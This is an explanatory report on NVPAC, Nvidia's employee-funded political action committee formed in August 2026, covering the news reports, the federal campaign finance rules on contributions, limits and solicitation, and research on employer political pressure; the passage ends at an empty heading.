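# Nvidia's employee-funded political action committee, formed in August 2026

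## What Nvidia set up in August 2026

Nvidia, the American chip company, registered a federal political action committee called NVPAC with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 27 August 2026. The FEC enforces US campaign finance law and publishes political committees' reports. NVPAC takes voluntary contributions from Nvidia employees and can give the money to candidates for federal office and to party committees. According to press reports, it will back politicians whose positions suit the company on AI regulation, chip exports and several other subjects. The midterm elections for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate took place on 3 November 2026, 68 days after the registration.

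Nvidia's best-known product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that carries out many calculations at once. Nvidia says it invented the GPU in 1999 and links its early growth to PC gaming. AI developers now use GPUs in data centres to train and run their models, and Nvidia is now the largest supplier of GPUs for that work, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia looks to set up an employee-funded political action committee*. Laws that limit where the chips can go or what buyers can do with them can therefore directly affect Nvidia's sales.

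### The committee and Nvidia's other political money

A political action committee, or PAC, is a registered body that collects money and gives or spends it to influence elections. A company that sets up a PAC to support candidates directly may not put its own funds in, so the money has to come from individuals, as the Korean business daily Herald Economy's *엔비디아, 美중간선거 앞두고 정치자금 모금기구 설립* (2026) explained. Nvidia created its PAC, and its employees fund it.

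Lobbying is paid contact with lawmakers or officials about policy, which is different from contributing to a campaign. If someone on Nvidia's payroll meets a senator's staff to argue against a bill on chip exports, that is lobbying, and the company pays for it. An Nvidia manager might also give $200 to NVPAC, which then sends a cheque to the same senator's re-election campaign. The cheque is an election contribution, partly funded by the manager. The two activities are easy to confuse because both can involve the same senator. Lee (2026) merges them in the headline *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*.

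Nvidia and its staff already had several ways of putting money into politics. The company gave $1 million to the fund for Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, which was not a campaign, as TechRadar noted. Herald Economy reported that two Nvidia vice presidents had given $443,000 of their own money to the Republican National Committee, without going through an Nvidia committee. The company also spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

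NVPAC takes personal money, as the Republican National Committee did from the two vice presidents, but it donates that money in Nvidia's name and with the company's policy goals in mind. An employee can give the committee at most $5,000 a year, a small fraction of what the vice presidents gave their party, so its purpose can hardly be to let wealthy executives give more than they already could. Instead, it lets employees pool their gifts. A campaign that might never notice forty separate gifts of $100 will notice $4,000 from Nvidia's committee.

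Nvidia's *Public Policy and U.S. Federal Lobbying Compliance* (2025), last updated eleven months before the committee was formed, required approval from the government relations and legal departments before anyone used Nvidia funds for a party, candidate, committee or organisation. The vice president of external affairs and the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, both had a part in that approval. The policy did not cover employees' personal contributions. With NVPAC, Nvidia offers employees a way to make such contributions through the company's own committee.

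Nvidia had been expanding its presence in Washington for about a year and a half by then. It registered its first federal lobbyists in March 2025, according to Herald Economy, and in October 2025 it held GTC, its developer conference, in Washington for the first time.

### How the news came out

Bloomberg Government, a news service that covers federal policy, first reported the committee. Reuters followed on 27 August with a short wire story, *Nvidia to start employee-funded US political action committee* (Rozen, 2026). The story relied on one unnamed source "familiar with the plans", who said Nvidia would start the committee and gave its name as NVPAC. Rozen described the committee as a way for Nvidia to step up its efforts to influence US policy, and noted that Meta and Google had already created committees to spend money on elections.

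Most of the later coverage relies on one of these two reports. Herald Economy drew on Reuters on 27 August, as did TechRadar on 29 August. On 28 August, Lee in the technology paper Digitimes and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* both drew on Bloomberg. The Tom's Hardware article has the fullest account of the committee's terms. The Reuters and Bloomberg reports may not be independent, since the same person could have spoken to both newsrooms.

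Tom's Hardware relayed Bloomberg's report of the registration, so the account is second-hand, but it can be checked against a public record. A committee registers by filing a dated form called a Statement of Organization, which the FEC puts online. The $5,000 ceiling doesn't depend on either outlet's reporting, because federal law sets it.

The PAC's name is less certain because it comes from Rozen's source. It is very likely the name people will use, but the registered name is probably longer, since FEC rules require the official name of a company's PAC to include the company's full name. The form also identifies the treasurer, without whom a committee may not accept or spend money. Neither Rozen nor TechRadar named the treasurer.

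Bloomberg described what Nvidia told its employees, and Tom's Hardware paraphrased that description, adding the word "reportedly". The gist is probably accurate, but the exact wording is not reliable.

The accounts conflict on whether the committee existed yet. TechRadar wrote on Saturday 29 August that Nvidia "plans to set up" a committee and "might be getting involved". Tom's Hardware had written a day earlier that the committee was on the FEC's register as of Thursday 27 August.

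Tom's Hardware is the better source here. TechRadar cited only Reuters, and Rozen had used the future tense on the day the committee registered, which was reasonable because a committee can register with the FEC before it asks for donations. TechRadar was still using the future tense two days later. Its article also gets a date wrong, placing Elon Musk's $242 million in support for Trump before "the 2025 election", which was held in November 2024. Lee's wording, that Nvidia "has formed" a committee, agrees with Tom's Hardware. Both drew on Bloomberg, so their agreement is useful only as evidence that Tom's Hardware did not misread its source.

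Nvidia may have created the committee shortly before it registered on 27 August, because a company has ten days after setting up a PAC to file the form. Registration does not show that the committee had collected or spent any money. Registering at the end of August left it only about two months to raise and distribute contributions before the early November election.

### What Nvidia told its employees

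Nvidia addressed its message to the employees who may contribute, a smaller group than its US workforce of 19,000. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told them that Congress's decisions in the next few years could greatly affect AI companies and how people use AI day to day. It added that policymakers were paying increasing attention to its industry, and that decisions in Washington affect both its own business and its customers' ability to obtain and deploy its products.

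The point about customers is the most concrete. A Chinese buyer's ability to obtain a chip depends on export controls, the US government's limits on selling certain goods abroad. A customer's ability to deploy it may depend on rules for AI systems, or on permission to build a data centre and connect it to the power grid. An employee reading the message would learn that such decisions matter to the company, but not which decisions Nvidia wants, and would have to trust the committee on that.

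Tom's Hardware also reported that the committee will look for politicians who agree with Nvidia on issues such as AI regulation, export controls, education, infrastructure spending and workforce policy. Some of these affect Nvidia more directly than others. A change in export controls can open or close a national market for its chips within weeks. Education policy might increase the supply of engineers over many years, which many employers outside the chip industry would also want. The list is broad enough that the committee could use it to explain a contribution to almost any member of Congress.

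NVPAC may give to federal candidates from both parties and to party committees, but this does not commit it to any particular balance between the parties. Its reports to the FEC will show how it divides its contributions to candidates, because a PAC has to itemise them.

Herald Economy went beyond the message and judged that Nvidia was probably trying to head off restrictions on chip exports to China and on open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its reasons were that Nvidia had lost nearly all of its Chinese market in 2025 and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in effect led a joint industry letter against regulating open models. Nvidia had also told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of stock markets, on 26 August, the day before the registration, that restrictions on the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and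 Kimi could hurt its results. Open models matter to Nvidia because it sells the hardware that people need to run them.

Such a filing is good evidence of what worries Nvidia, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors about risks. It is weaker evidence of why Nvidia formed a PAC that week, because committees take time to prepare and the two dates may be close by chance. Still, a connection would fit the fields that Tom's Hardware listed. These include export controls and AI regulation, and limits on open-weight models would fall under the latter.

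TechRadar pointed to the domestic fight over data centres as a possible motive. It reported that public opposition had cancelled or delayed $130 billion worth of AI data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026, and that state politicians were introducing moratoriums. The motive is plausible, because fewer data centres would mean fewer GPUs sold, and infrastructure is among the listed fields. But NVPAC is poorly suited to this fight. States, counties and towns make many of the decisions, while the contributions that Tom's Hardware described go to federal candidates and party committees. NVPAC could support members of Congress who favour a national policy on data centres, but this would do little to change a county board's decision to reject a project.

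Nvidia has not said publicly which of these readings is right. It refused to comment on the plans, according to TechRadar, and Rozen's story includes no statement from the company.

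## How federal law treats a company's political action committee

Nvidia cannot legally give any of its own money to a candidate for Congress. Section 30118 of title 52 of the US Code, part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, bans such contributions from all corporations and labour unions. Congress passed the first version of the ban in 1907, out of concern that large companies were buying influence with elected officials. Courts have since accepted another reason for the ban, that it stops people from using companies to get round the limits on individual contributions. Without the ban, an executive who had already given a senator the legal maximum could have the company give more.

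The same section contains the exception that makes NVPAC possible. A company may pay to set up, run and raise money for a "separate segregated fund", or SSF, the legal name for a corporate PAC. The FEC's *Understanding the SSF and its connected organization* explains that the name refers to the fund's bank account, which has to be separate from the company's treasury. The company, legally called the "connected organization", may still control the fund.

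Whether a contribution is legal therefore depends much more on whose money it is than on who chooses the candidate. If an engineering director gives NVPAC $500, Nvidia's appointees can legally send it to a senator she didn't choose, because the money was hers. Nvidia cannot legally give a senator $500 from its sales revenue, even if all its employees support that senator.

### Setting up and running the fund

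A PAC must register within ten days of being established. The FEC's *Registering the SSF* gives three examples of what counts as establishment: the board votes to create the fund, the company selects officers to run it, or someone pays its first operating expenses. If Nvidia met the deadline, it took its first such step no earlier than 17 August 2026.

*Section 30103* of the same title requires the registration form to identify the committee's treasurer, the person who keeps its records and the company that sponsors it. The committee's official name includes the company's, so someone reading a senator's list of donors can tell which company it belongs to. The committee may use a recognisable abbreviation on its cheques and letterhead. The treasurer signs the committee's reports and is responsible for checking that each contribution is legal. Nvidia can appoint one of its own employees as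 treasurer.

Although federal law bans company contributions, Nvidia may pay all of the committee's running costs, including salaries, office space, phones, bank charges and the cost of asking employees for money. The law does not limit this spending, and the company does not have to report it to the FEC. If employees gave $200,000 in a year and the committee cost $150,000 to run, NVPAC could give candidates the full $200,000, while a PAC that had to cover its own costs would have $50,000 left for them. NVPAC's public reports would not show the $150,000 that Nvidia had spent.

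Nvidia can also decide who chooses the recipients. Many companies leave the choice to a board of managers and government relations staff. A company may write bylaws for its PAC but doesn't have to, and it files them with the FEC only if the agency asks. Contributors have no legal right to vote on gifts or to withhold their share of the money from a candidate they dislike. Press coverage of NVPAC has not described who makes its decisions.

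### What Nvidia can pay for

Nvidia may pay the salary of a full-time manager for NVPAC because it is a running cost. But if the manager spends every afternoon working for a senator's campaign while on Nvidia's payroll, Nvidia is making an illegal contribution to the senator.

Federal law bars Nvidia from giving any money to the senator's campaign, and bars the campaign from accepting it. The ban also covers free or discounted goods and services. If Nvidia let the campaign use its GPUs free of charge, the amount other customers pay for that use would count as a contribution. Nvidia also could not pay its managers bonuses to reimburse them for donations to NVPAC, because the donations would then be the company's money.

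Nvidia could usually give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, which is a different kind of committee. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) defines super PACs as "independent expenditure-only political committees" and states that they may accept unlimited contributions, including from corporations. An independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign, such as a television advertisement that the candidate's staff did not help plan. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies have a constitutional right to make unlimited independent expenditures. A federal appeals court ruled the same year that a group that makes only independent expenditures may take contributions of any size.

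Nvidia could therefore give $10 million to a super PAC that then spends it on advertisements for the senator, although a $10 cheque to the senator's campaign would violate federal law. The courts reason that a candidate who has no say over the spending is less likely to have promised anything in return. If the super PAC planned its advertisements with the campaign, the spending would count as a contribution and would no longer be protected.

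Nvidia may fund a super PAC unless it is negotiating or carrying out a federal contract, in which case it may not contribute to any federal political committee. This ban would apply only if Nvidia itself, rather than a subsidiary or a reseller of its chips, was the contractor when it gave the money. The ban would not affect NVPAC, since contractors may still sponsor a corporate PAC.

Nvidia employees could also start a PAC without the company's sponsorship, which the FEC calls a nonconnected committee. It could seek contributions from anyone in the country who may legally give, whereas a corporate PAC may ask only certain people connected with the company. Nvidia could not pay the committee's running costs, so it would have to cover them from the money it raised. Under the FEC's *Registering as a nonconnected PAC*, it would have to register only once it had raised or spent more than $1,000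 in a calendar year.

An employee who would rather choose the candidate can give directly. The limit in 2025–26 was $3,500 per election, and because the primary and general elections count separately, one person could give a candidate $7,000 over the two years (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). This limit is separate from the $5,000 a year that the same person may give to NVPAC, so an employee could give the maximum to both.

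### How much NVPAC can give

The limits on a PAC's gifts depend on whether it has become a multicandidate committee. To qualify, it must have been on the FEC's register for at least six months, received contributions from more than 50 people and given to at least five federal candidates, according to the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)*. The FEC's chart for 2025–26 gives these limits:

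| Contribution | Before multicandidate status | After multicandidate status |
|---|---|---|
| One person to NVPAC | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year |
| NVPAC to a candidate | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election |
| NVPAC to a national party committee | $44,300 a year | $15,000 a year |
| NVPAC to each special account of a national party committee | $132,900 a year | $45,000 a year |
| NVPAC to a party's state, district and local committees, combined | $10,000 a year | $5,000 a year |
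| NVPAC to another PAC | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year |

The special accounts pay for party headquarters buildings, for election recounts and other legal proceedings, and for presidential nominating conventions. The last row covers PACs that give to other federal committees. It does not cover super PACs, which can take any amount.

NVPAC could not have become a multicandidate committee in time for the 2026 midterms. It registered on 27 August 2026, so the required six months end on 27 February 2027, almost four months after election day. NVPAC should easily find 51 donors at a company of Nvidia's size, and it could meet the candidate requirement by contributing to five candidates, but it would still have to wait the full six months.

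NVPAC could therefore give each candidate up to $3,500 per election in the midterms. Most states had already held their primaries by the end of August, so most candidates could receive at most $3,500 from it, for the general election. A candidate with a September primary could have received $7,000 across both elections. An older corporate PAC with multicandidate status could give $5,000 per election, or $10,000 for both.

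These are small sums for a Senate campaign, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. A corporate PAC makes up for this by giving to many candidates, which it can do because, as the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* notes, federal law does not limit its total contributions. NVPAC would need $350,000 to give $3,500 to each of 100 candidates. It could raise that from 70 employees who each gave the maximum, or from 3,500 who each gave $100.

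Multicandidate status lowers the limits on a PAC's gifts to parties, although it is often described as a promotion. Each party has three national committees with separate limits: the national committee and the campaign committees for the House and the Senate. Before it qualifies, NVPAC could give $44,300 a year to each of the six committees, or $265,800 in total. Afterwards it could give them a total of $90,000 a year. A PAC that gives mainly to parties could keep the higher limits by giving to no more than four candidates, but this would suit few companies that want to be known to many members of Congress.

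The gap between the two candidate limits has also been narrowing, because the $3,500 limit rises with inflation every two years while the $5,000 limit stays the same. The 2025–26 limits applied to the election cycle that ended on 3 November 2026, and the FEC normally announces the next set early in the following year. NVPAC can qualify for the $5,000 limit in late February 2027 at the earliest, and the extra amount it can then give a candidate may be a little less than $1,500 per election.

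The committee must notify the FEC within ten days of qualifying as a multicandidate committee. From then on, it must also tell each candidate it gives money to, in writing, that it has this status, and it can print the statement on its cheques, according to the FEC's *Gaining multicandidate status*. Campaigns need to know because they are also responsible for refusing money above the limit.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on party spending

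Gifts to parties became more useful to donors two months before NVPAC registered. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* that Congress may not limit what parties spend in coordination with their own candidates. A party's spending is coordinated if, for example, it pays for an advertisement and works out the script and timing with the candidate's staff. Until the ruling, the law capped this spending at an amount that depended on the office and the voting-age population.

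The Republican committees for Senate and House campaigns had brought the case in 2022 with two candidates, one of them JD Vance, now the vice president. They lost in the appeals court, which considered itself bound by *Colorado II*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision. In that case the Court had upheld the limits partly because donors might use the party to get around the limit on direct gifts to candidates. A donor who had reached that limit and wanted a favour from a candidate could give a much larger sum to the party, which would spend it as the candidate wished.

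The Court overruled *Colorado II*. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion said that the only corruption that can justify limits on campaign money is the exchange of contributions for official acts. The government may also guard against donors who try to evade the limits on direct gifts, but the majority thought two other rules did this well enough. Under the earmarking rule, money that a donor gives to a party and directs to a particular candidate counts towards the donor's limit for that candidate. The other rule requires parties and candidates to disclose their contributions and spending, which the public can now look up online.

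None of this changed the amounts in the table. *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, confirmed that the limits for corporate PACs stayed the same and predicted that national parties would gain power over campaign spending.

The change affects NVPAC indirectly. NVPAC could give a senator's campaign $3,500 for the general election, but it could give the party's Senate campaign committee $44,300, and that committee can now spend as much as it likes on advertisements planned with the senator. If NVPAC asked for the money to go to that senator, the whole sum would count towards the $3,500 limit, so it would have to leave the choice to the party. Giving to the party is therefore a poor way to win one lawmaker's gratitude, though it might earn some goodwill among the party's leaders.

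### What NVPAC must report, and what is known so far

A corporate PAC reports to the FEC every contribution it makes to a candidate, however small, and the name, occupation and employer of each person who has given it more than $200 in a calendar year. An employee who gives $10 from every fortnightly pay cheque will be named, because she will have given $260 after a full year. If a colleague gives $100 once, the PAC will include it in a total without naming him.

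In an election year, a PAC can report monthly or quarterly. On the quarterly schedule, NVPAC's first report was due on 15 October 2026 and covered the period to the end of September. PACs on either schedule also had to file a report by 3 December covering the weeks around the election, up to 23 November. The year-end report is due next, on 31 January 2027, and will cover the rest of 2026.

News coverage up to early December does not appear to report how much NVPAC had raised or given, or to name any recipient. This is only weak evidence that the committee was inactive, because a new PAC's first few cheques are rarely news and reporters were busy with an election in which far more AI money came from other sources. If NVPAC filed on schedule, its first reports should already be in the FEC's public database under its registered name, even if it raised and spent nothing.

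The same gifts would also appear in the recipients' reports, because a campaign has to list every contribution from a PAC. Campaigns must disclose contributions of $1,000 or more within 48 hours if they arrive in roughly the last three weeks before an election. A $3,500 cheque from NVPAC in the second half of October would therefore have been visible to anyone who checked the filings before most people voted.

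### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC could publish these reports in 2026 but could not punish anyone for breaking the rules. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to make most decisions. It lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, and by early December 2026 only two commissioners were left, both Democrats, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). NVPAC registered and the midterms took place during the agency's longest period without a quorum.

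Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that without a quorum the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce campaign finance law. The law stays in force, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The FEC also cannot issue advisory opinions, its formal answers to committees that are unsure whether a plan is legal. If Nvidia's lawyers had a question about NVPAC that the existing rules did not settle, they had to rely on their own judgement.

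FEC staff still routinely check reports for missing information and excessive contributions. If NVPAC had mistakenly given a candidate $5,000 for the general election, staff could have noticed that the contribution was $1,500 over the limit and written to the committee. But if NVPAC and the campaign had ignored the letter, the commissioners could not have voted to open an investigation or seek a fine.

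A backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases built up in the meantime, and nearly a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Some donors and committees will probably escape punishment because their cases are too old. The gap offers much less protection to a committee that started in August 2026, since the FEC could pursue a violation from that autumn until the autumn of 2031.

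The FEC was also close to regaining its quorum. President Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, and a Senate committee approved them on 1 December. On 7 December, Greenwood reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) that the full Senate would probably confirm them that evening. With two Democrats and two Republicans, the FEC would have exactly the four commissioners it needs for a quorum, so every enforcement decision would require all four to agree.

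## What "employee-funded" and "voluntary" mean

TechRadar called NVPAC "employee-funded", which is accurate for the money that reaches candidates. But Nvidia is not allowed to ask all its employees for contributions, and some employees are not allowed to give.

### Whom Nvidia may ask

A company may ask for PAC contributions at any time only from its restricted class, which consists of its stockholders, its executive and administrative staff, and the families of both. The FEC's *Solicitable class of corporation* limits "families" to people who live in the same household. Nvidia could ask an engineer's husband for a contribution at any time, and he would have his own $5,000 yearly limit.

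The legal category of "executive and administrative" personnel extends well beyond senior management. According to the regulations in the eCFR's *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*, it covers employees who earn a salary rather than an hourly wage and have policymaking, managerial, professional or supervisory responsibilities. The regulations list engineers as an example of professionals, so a salaried chip designer two years out of university who manages nobody is in the restricted class. Nvidia designs chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to other companies, so most of its US employees probably qualify, whereas most employees of a supermarket chain would not.

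A salary alone is not enough to meet the definition, though companies sometimes assume it is, according to Covington's *Communicating with the Restricted Class* (2016). A salaried assistant who keeps an executive's diary, for example, probably lacks the required responsibilities. The definition also excludes professionals represented by a union, salaried foremen who supervise hourly workers, and consultants who are not employees.

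Any of these people can still enter the class by owning shares. To count as a stockholder for this purpose, a person must have a vested interest in the stock, the power to decide how to vote it and the right to receive dividends. This could widen the class at Nvidia, which pays staff partly in restricted stock units, or promises of shares to be delivered over time. The units generally vest over four years, according to NVIDIA's *Stock-Based Compensation*, and employees may also put up to 25% of their earnings into a share purchase plan.

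Suppose the assistant joins Nvidia with 200 unvested units. These give her no votes, so Nvidia cannot treat her as a stockholder. Once the first units vest, the company may ask her for contributions as often as it likes, as long as she keeps at least one share. Nvidia would therefore have to check share records as well as job titles to know whom it could ask.

If a retirement plan automatically reinvests dividends on company shares, the FEC treats an employee in the plan as a stockholder only if she can withdraw at least one share without a penalty or suspension. *Corporate PACs and Employee-Stockholders*, an article from the early 2000s on the law firm Wiley's site, noted that a 2001 tax law had encouraged companies to offer dividends in cash. It predicted that this would let PACs ask for contributions from hourly workers and secretaries they previously could not ask.

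The stockholder rule also covers people who have never worked for Nvidia. A retired teacher with ten Nvidia shares in her own brokerage account is in the restricted class, but someone who holds Nvidia only through an index fund is not, because the fund votes the shares. Nvidia could legally ask many outside investors for contributions, so it is partly Nvidia's choice to keep NVPAC employee-funded.

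Nvidia may ask its remaining employees for contributions only twice a calendar year, by letter to their homes. Under the FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class*, their replies go to a custodian, such as a bank. The custodian may not tell the company who refused, who made a single gift of $50 or less, or who made several gifts totaling $200 or less. Nvidia may not collect these contributions through payroll deduction.

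This procedure protects lower-ranking staff well, because their managers cannot find out who refused. Engineers in the restricted class have no such anonymity, because NVPAC will know which of them have given and can work out which have not.

Outside these rules, Nvidia may not ask for money, but NVPAC may accept it. For example, the committee can keep a cheque that an hourly technician sends unprompted. Nvidia may not advertise that it would accept such a cheque, because the FEC counts that as a request. The FEC also counts information on how to contribute and encouragement. Its *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 1* (2025) gives an example of encouragement, a message that praised employees' enthusiasm for their company's PAC without asking for money.

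An Nvidia executive who praised NVPAC at a meeting of all US staff would therefore be soliciting everyone in the room. The executive could safely announce that the committee exists and how much it has raised. An accidental solicitation would not be a violation if Nvidia had used its best efforts to follow the rules and corrected the mistake promptly.

### Employees who are not US citizens

Foreign nationals may not contribute to any US election, and nobody may ask them to. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* defines them as people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents (green card holders). Permanent residents may give on the same terms as citizens.

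An engineer who has spent eight years at Nvidia's California headquarters on a work visa therefore may not give to NVPAC. Covington's *Compliance with Ban on Contributions from Foreign Nationals* (2016) explains that even a long-term visa does not count as permanent residence. Her job puts her in the restricted class, and she might own a lot of Nvidia stock, but neither fact exempts her from the ban on contributions from foreign nationals. If she has applied for a green card, she may not give until she receives it. If her husband is a citizen, he may give his own money, but not money she supplies.

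The ban also prevents the same engineer, however senior she is, from taking part in decisions about which candidates NVPAC supports or how to run it.

A PAC breaks the law if it knowingly accepts a foreign national's money, and "knowingly" includes ignoring facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask whether the donor is a foreign national. Nvidia would struggle to claim it didn't know this about its own staff, since US employers have to check their employees' right to work and often sponsor their visas. The simplest precaution is to leave foreign nationals off the PAC's mailing list. The Public Affairs Council's *Corporate PAC Insight Session*, a training text, advises PAC staff not to approach noncitizen employees without a green card.

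Most of Nvidia's foreign workforce cannot contribute for the same reason. The company has about 6,000 employees in Israel, many of whom became millionaires through its shares, according to *ההייטקיסטים חוששים* (2026) in the Israeli business daily Globes. Even those who own stock could give only if they are US citizens or permanent residents.

### What makes a contribution voluntary

The regulations define a voluntary contribution by how the PAC obtained it. A PAC may not use money obtained through force, job discrimination, financial reprisal or the threat of any of these. It also may not use money that employees had to pay to get or keep their jobs, even if they could get it back on request.

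Each time Nvidia asks employees to contribute to the PAC, aloud or in writing, it must tell them that the fund has a political purpose and that they may refuse without reprisal. Calling the contribution "voluntary" is not enough, according to the FEC's *Notices required on SSF solicitations*. The word alone does not tell employees that a refusal won't affect, for example, their next promotion.

Nvidia may suggest an amount for employees to give, such as 0.5% of salary, but may not set a minimum. It must tell them that the amount is only a suggestion, that they may give more or less, and that the company will not favour or disadvantage them because of their decision.

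Payroll deduction is legal if the employee agrees beforehand and can cancel at any time. Employees can agree with a few clicks on a company website. The FEC's training materials describe a vice president who wants to deduct a dollar from every executive's pay unless the executive objects in writing. This would be illegal because silence does not count as consent.

The company may offer rewards such as mugs or raffle prizes, but if a prize costs more than a third of the money it brings in, the PAC has to refund the excess to the company. In the FEC's example, a company buys a $400 smart watch for a raffle that raises $900. A third of $900 is $300, so the PAC pays the company back $100.

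### When a manager asks

Under the regulations, a manager may ask an employee who reports to him for a contribution, but he must tell her the fund's purpose and her right to refuse, and he may not threaten her. If he says he will remember her answer at her next performance review, NVPAC may not use any money she gives as a result.

Suppose instead that the manager gives both notices correctly and adds that he hopes the whole team will join. That is probably legal. The employee may still give $200 because he decides her bonus, and the record would not distinguish her contribution from an enthusiastic colleague's. To avoid this, an employer could have people outside an employee's reporting line make the requests.

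An employee who felt threatened could report it to Nvidia's legal or human resources department, or anonymously through its Speak Up site. Nvidia's *Our Code* promises protection from retaliation. These measures help with an open threat, but an employee who only suspects that her refusal counted against her would have little to report.

### When the company matches a gift to charity

Nvidia may not reimburse an employee for her contribution, but it may give the same amount to a charity she chooses. If she gives NVPAC $500 and names a food bank, Nvidia can send the food bank $500 of company money. News coverage has not reported any such programme at NVPAC, but other companies have matched contributions this way for years. Coca-Cola paid $217,000 to employees' chosen charities in 2012 to match their PAC contributions, according to Roll Call's *Corporate Funds Used to Lure Employee Contributions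 to PAC* (2013).

A company may pay the matching money because the FEC treats it as a cost of asking for contributions. The FEC's *AO 2015-02* (2015), a summary of an advisory opinion for a railway company's PAC, explains that the contributor must not receive a tangible benefit from the company, the PAC or the charity in return. The employee therefore may not claim a tax deduction for Nvidia's matching gift to the food bank.

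Walmart went further, giving two dollars to charity for every dollar an employee gave its PAC. All the matching money went to a fund for Walmart employees in financial hardship. A complaint to the FEC alleged that Walmart was indirectly paying employees for their political contributions. The commissioners dismissed it by four votes to two (Burns and Kenny, 2016, *FEC Approves Two-to-One Charitable Matching Program*). They reasoned that making it cheaper for an employee to support a charity is not the same as paying her.

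That reasoning is open to doubt. Suppose an employee had planned to give $1,000 to the hardship fund. Under Walmart's programme she could give the PAC $500 instead, and the fund would still receive $1,000 while she kept the other $500. An employee who had not planned to give to the fund would gain no money, so the complaint was much stronger for regular donors than for everyone else.

In slides for PAC managers, Visconte (2025) listed higher participation and larger contributions among the benefits of matching. This is a practitioner's view, and the effect might be small at Nvidia because the company already matches ordinary charitable giving. Its employees gave more than $34 million in its 2026 financial year and directed nearly $30 million in company matching funds, according to NVIDIA's *FY26 Foundation Annual Report*. If an engineer gives $500 to a food bank and Nvidia matches it in full,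 the food bank gets $1,000. If she gave the $500 to NVPAC instead and Nvidia matched it with a gift to the food bank, the food bank would get $500.

### Whether employees give freely in practice

The law deals with threats and reprisals, but employees may also respond to unspoken pressure. Researchers have studied this mostly through surveys and public records of campaign contributions.

Employers in the United States commonly contact their workers about politics. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed roughly 1,000 workers in 2015 for the book *Politics at Work* (2018), and about one in four reported such contact. Workers who feared for their jobs were more likely to report going along with their employer's requests. The one-in-four figure covers much more than PAC contributions, including reminders to vote and requests to write to lawmakers. It also covers workers of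 all kinds, many of whom would have a harder time finding a new job than an Nvidia engineer.

Employees' contributions also tend to follow their chief executive's. Ilona Babenko, Viktar Fedaseyeu and Song Zhang (2020), in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?*, found that employees gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. People with similar politics might choose to work at the same company, so the researchers also looked at what happened when a chief executive left. The link held even when the departure was due to retirement or death. Because most of the workforce stays when a chief executive leaves, this is fairly good evidence of influence. It does not show whether employees were afraid, persuaded or better informed about the company's interests.

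*How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz, 2022) compared the giving of employees and company PACs at 12,737 US companies from 2003 to 2018. About 17% of employees' donations went to candidates whom their employer's PAC also supported. Some of this overlap would occur without any influence from the PAC, because employees and companies both give to well-known incumbents. To account for this, Stuckatz followed the same companies and legislators over time, and found that employees' giving to a legislator rose and fell with the PAC's.

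Both studies concern employees' direct contributions to candidates. Zhao Li's *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* (2018) instead examined donors to company PACs and found that they withhold money when the PAC supports politicians from the party they oppose. Li found the same pattern in a survey experiment with corporate PAC donors, who generally knew how their PAC divided its money between the parties. This suggests that many PAC donors feel free to stop giving, since people who felt forced to give would not cut their contributions over a few cheques to a party they oppose.

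These findings are compatible because the people in Li's study had already chosen to give and could punish the PAC by no longer contributing, while Hertel-Fernandez also surveyed people with much less security. Nvidia's engineers have skills that other employers want, so open coercion is less likely to work on them. Pressure is more plausible among managers who hope for promotion, since senior colleagues may expect them to contribute and NVPAC's reports will name everyone who gives more than $200 in a year.

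### Whose voice the committee carries

Companies often describe their PACs as the voice of their employees, and Microsoft added the words "Stakeholders Voluntary" to its committee's name in 2021. The idea that a PAC speaks for employees is partly right, because nobody has to contribute and every contributor can stop. If they all stopped, the committee would have no money to give.

But contributors usually don't choose the recipients. The law firm Venable's *Forming a Corporate Political Action Committee* describes a corporate PAC as "managed by, and part of, the corporation". According to undated slides by the law firm Skadden, 89% of corporate PACs have a board, and 40% of those boards include people from outside senior management. On the other 60%, senior managers alone make the decisions.

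Nvidia's September 2025 public policy document allowed contributions to candidates and causes that management concluded were in the company's best interests. That document predates NVPAC and concerned company support, so the committee may have different rules. But in its message to employees, Nvidia described a search for politicians who agree with the company and did not mention finding out what employees thought.

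NVPAC is therefore best understood as representing Nvidia's positions, with money from employees who agree with them or are at least willing to fund them. If 5% of the staff contribute, a senator would be wrong to treat a donation from NVPAC as the opinion of the whole workforce.

Employees can still influence such a committee by threatening to leave. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Microsoft consulted employees and then suspended its PAC's contributions to members of Congress who had voted against certifying the presidential election. Nvidia could go further and let contributors pick the candidates, which the regulations allow. It could then claim more credibly that NVPAC represents them, but the committee might support politicians who oppose the company's position on chip exports.

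### How much NVPAC could raise

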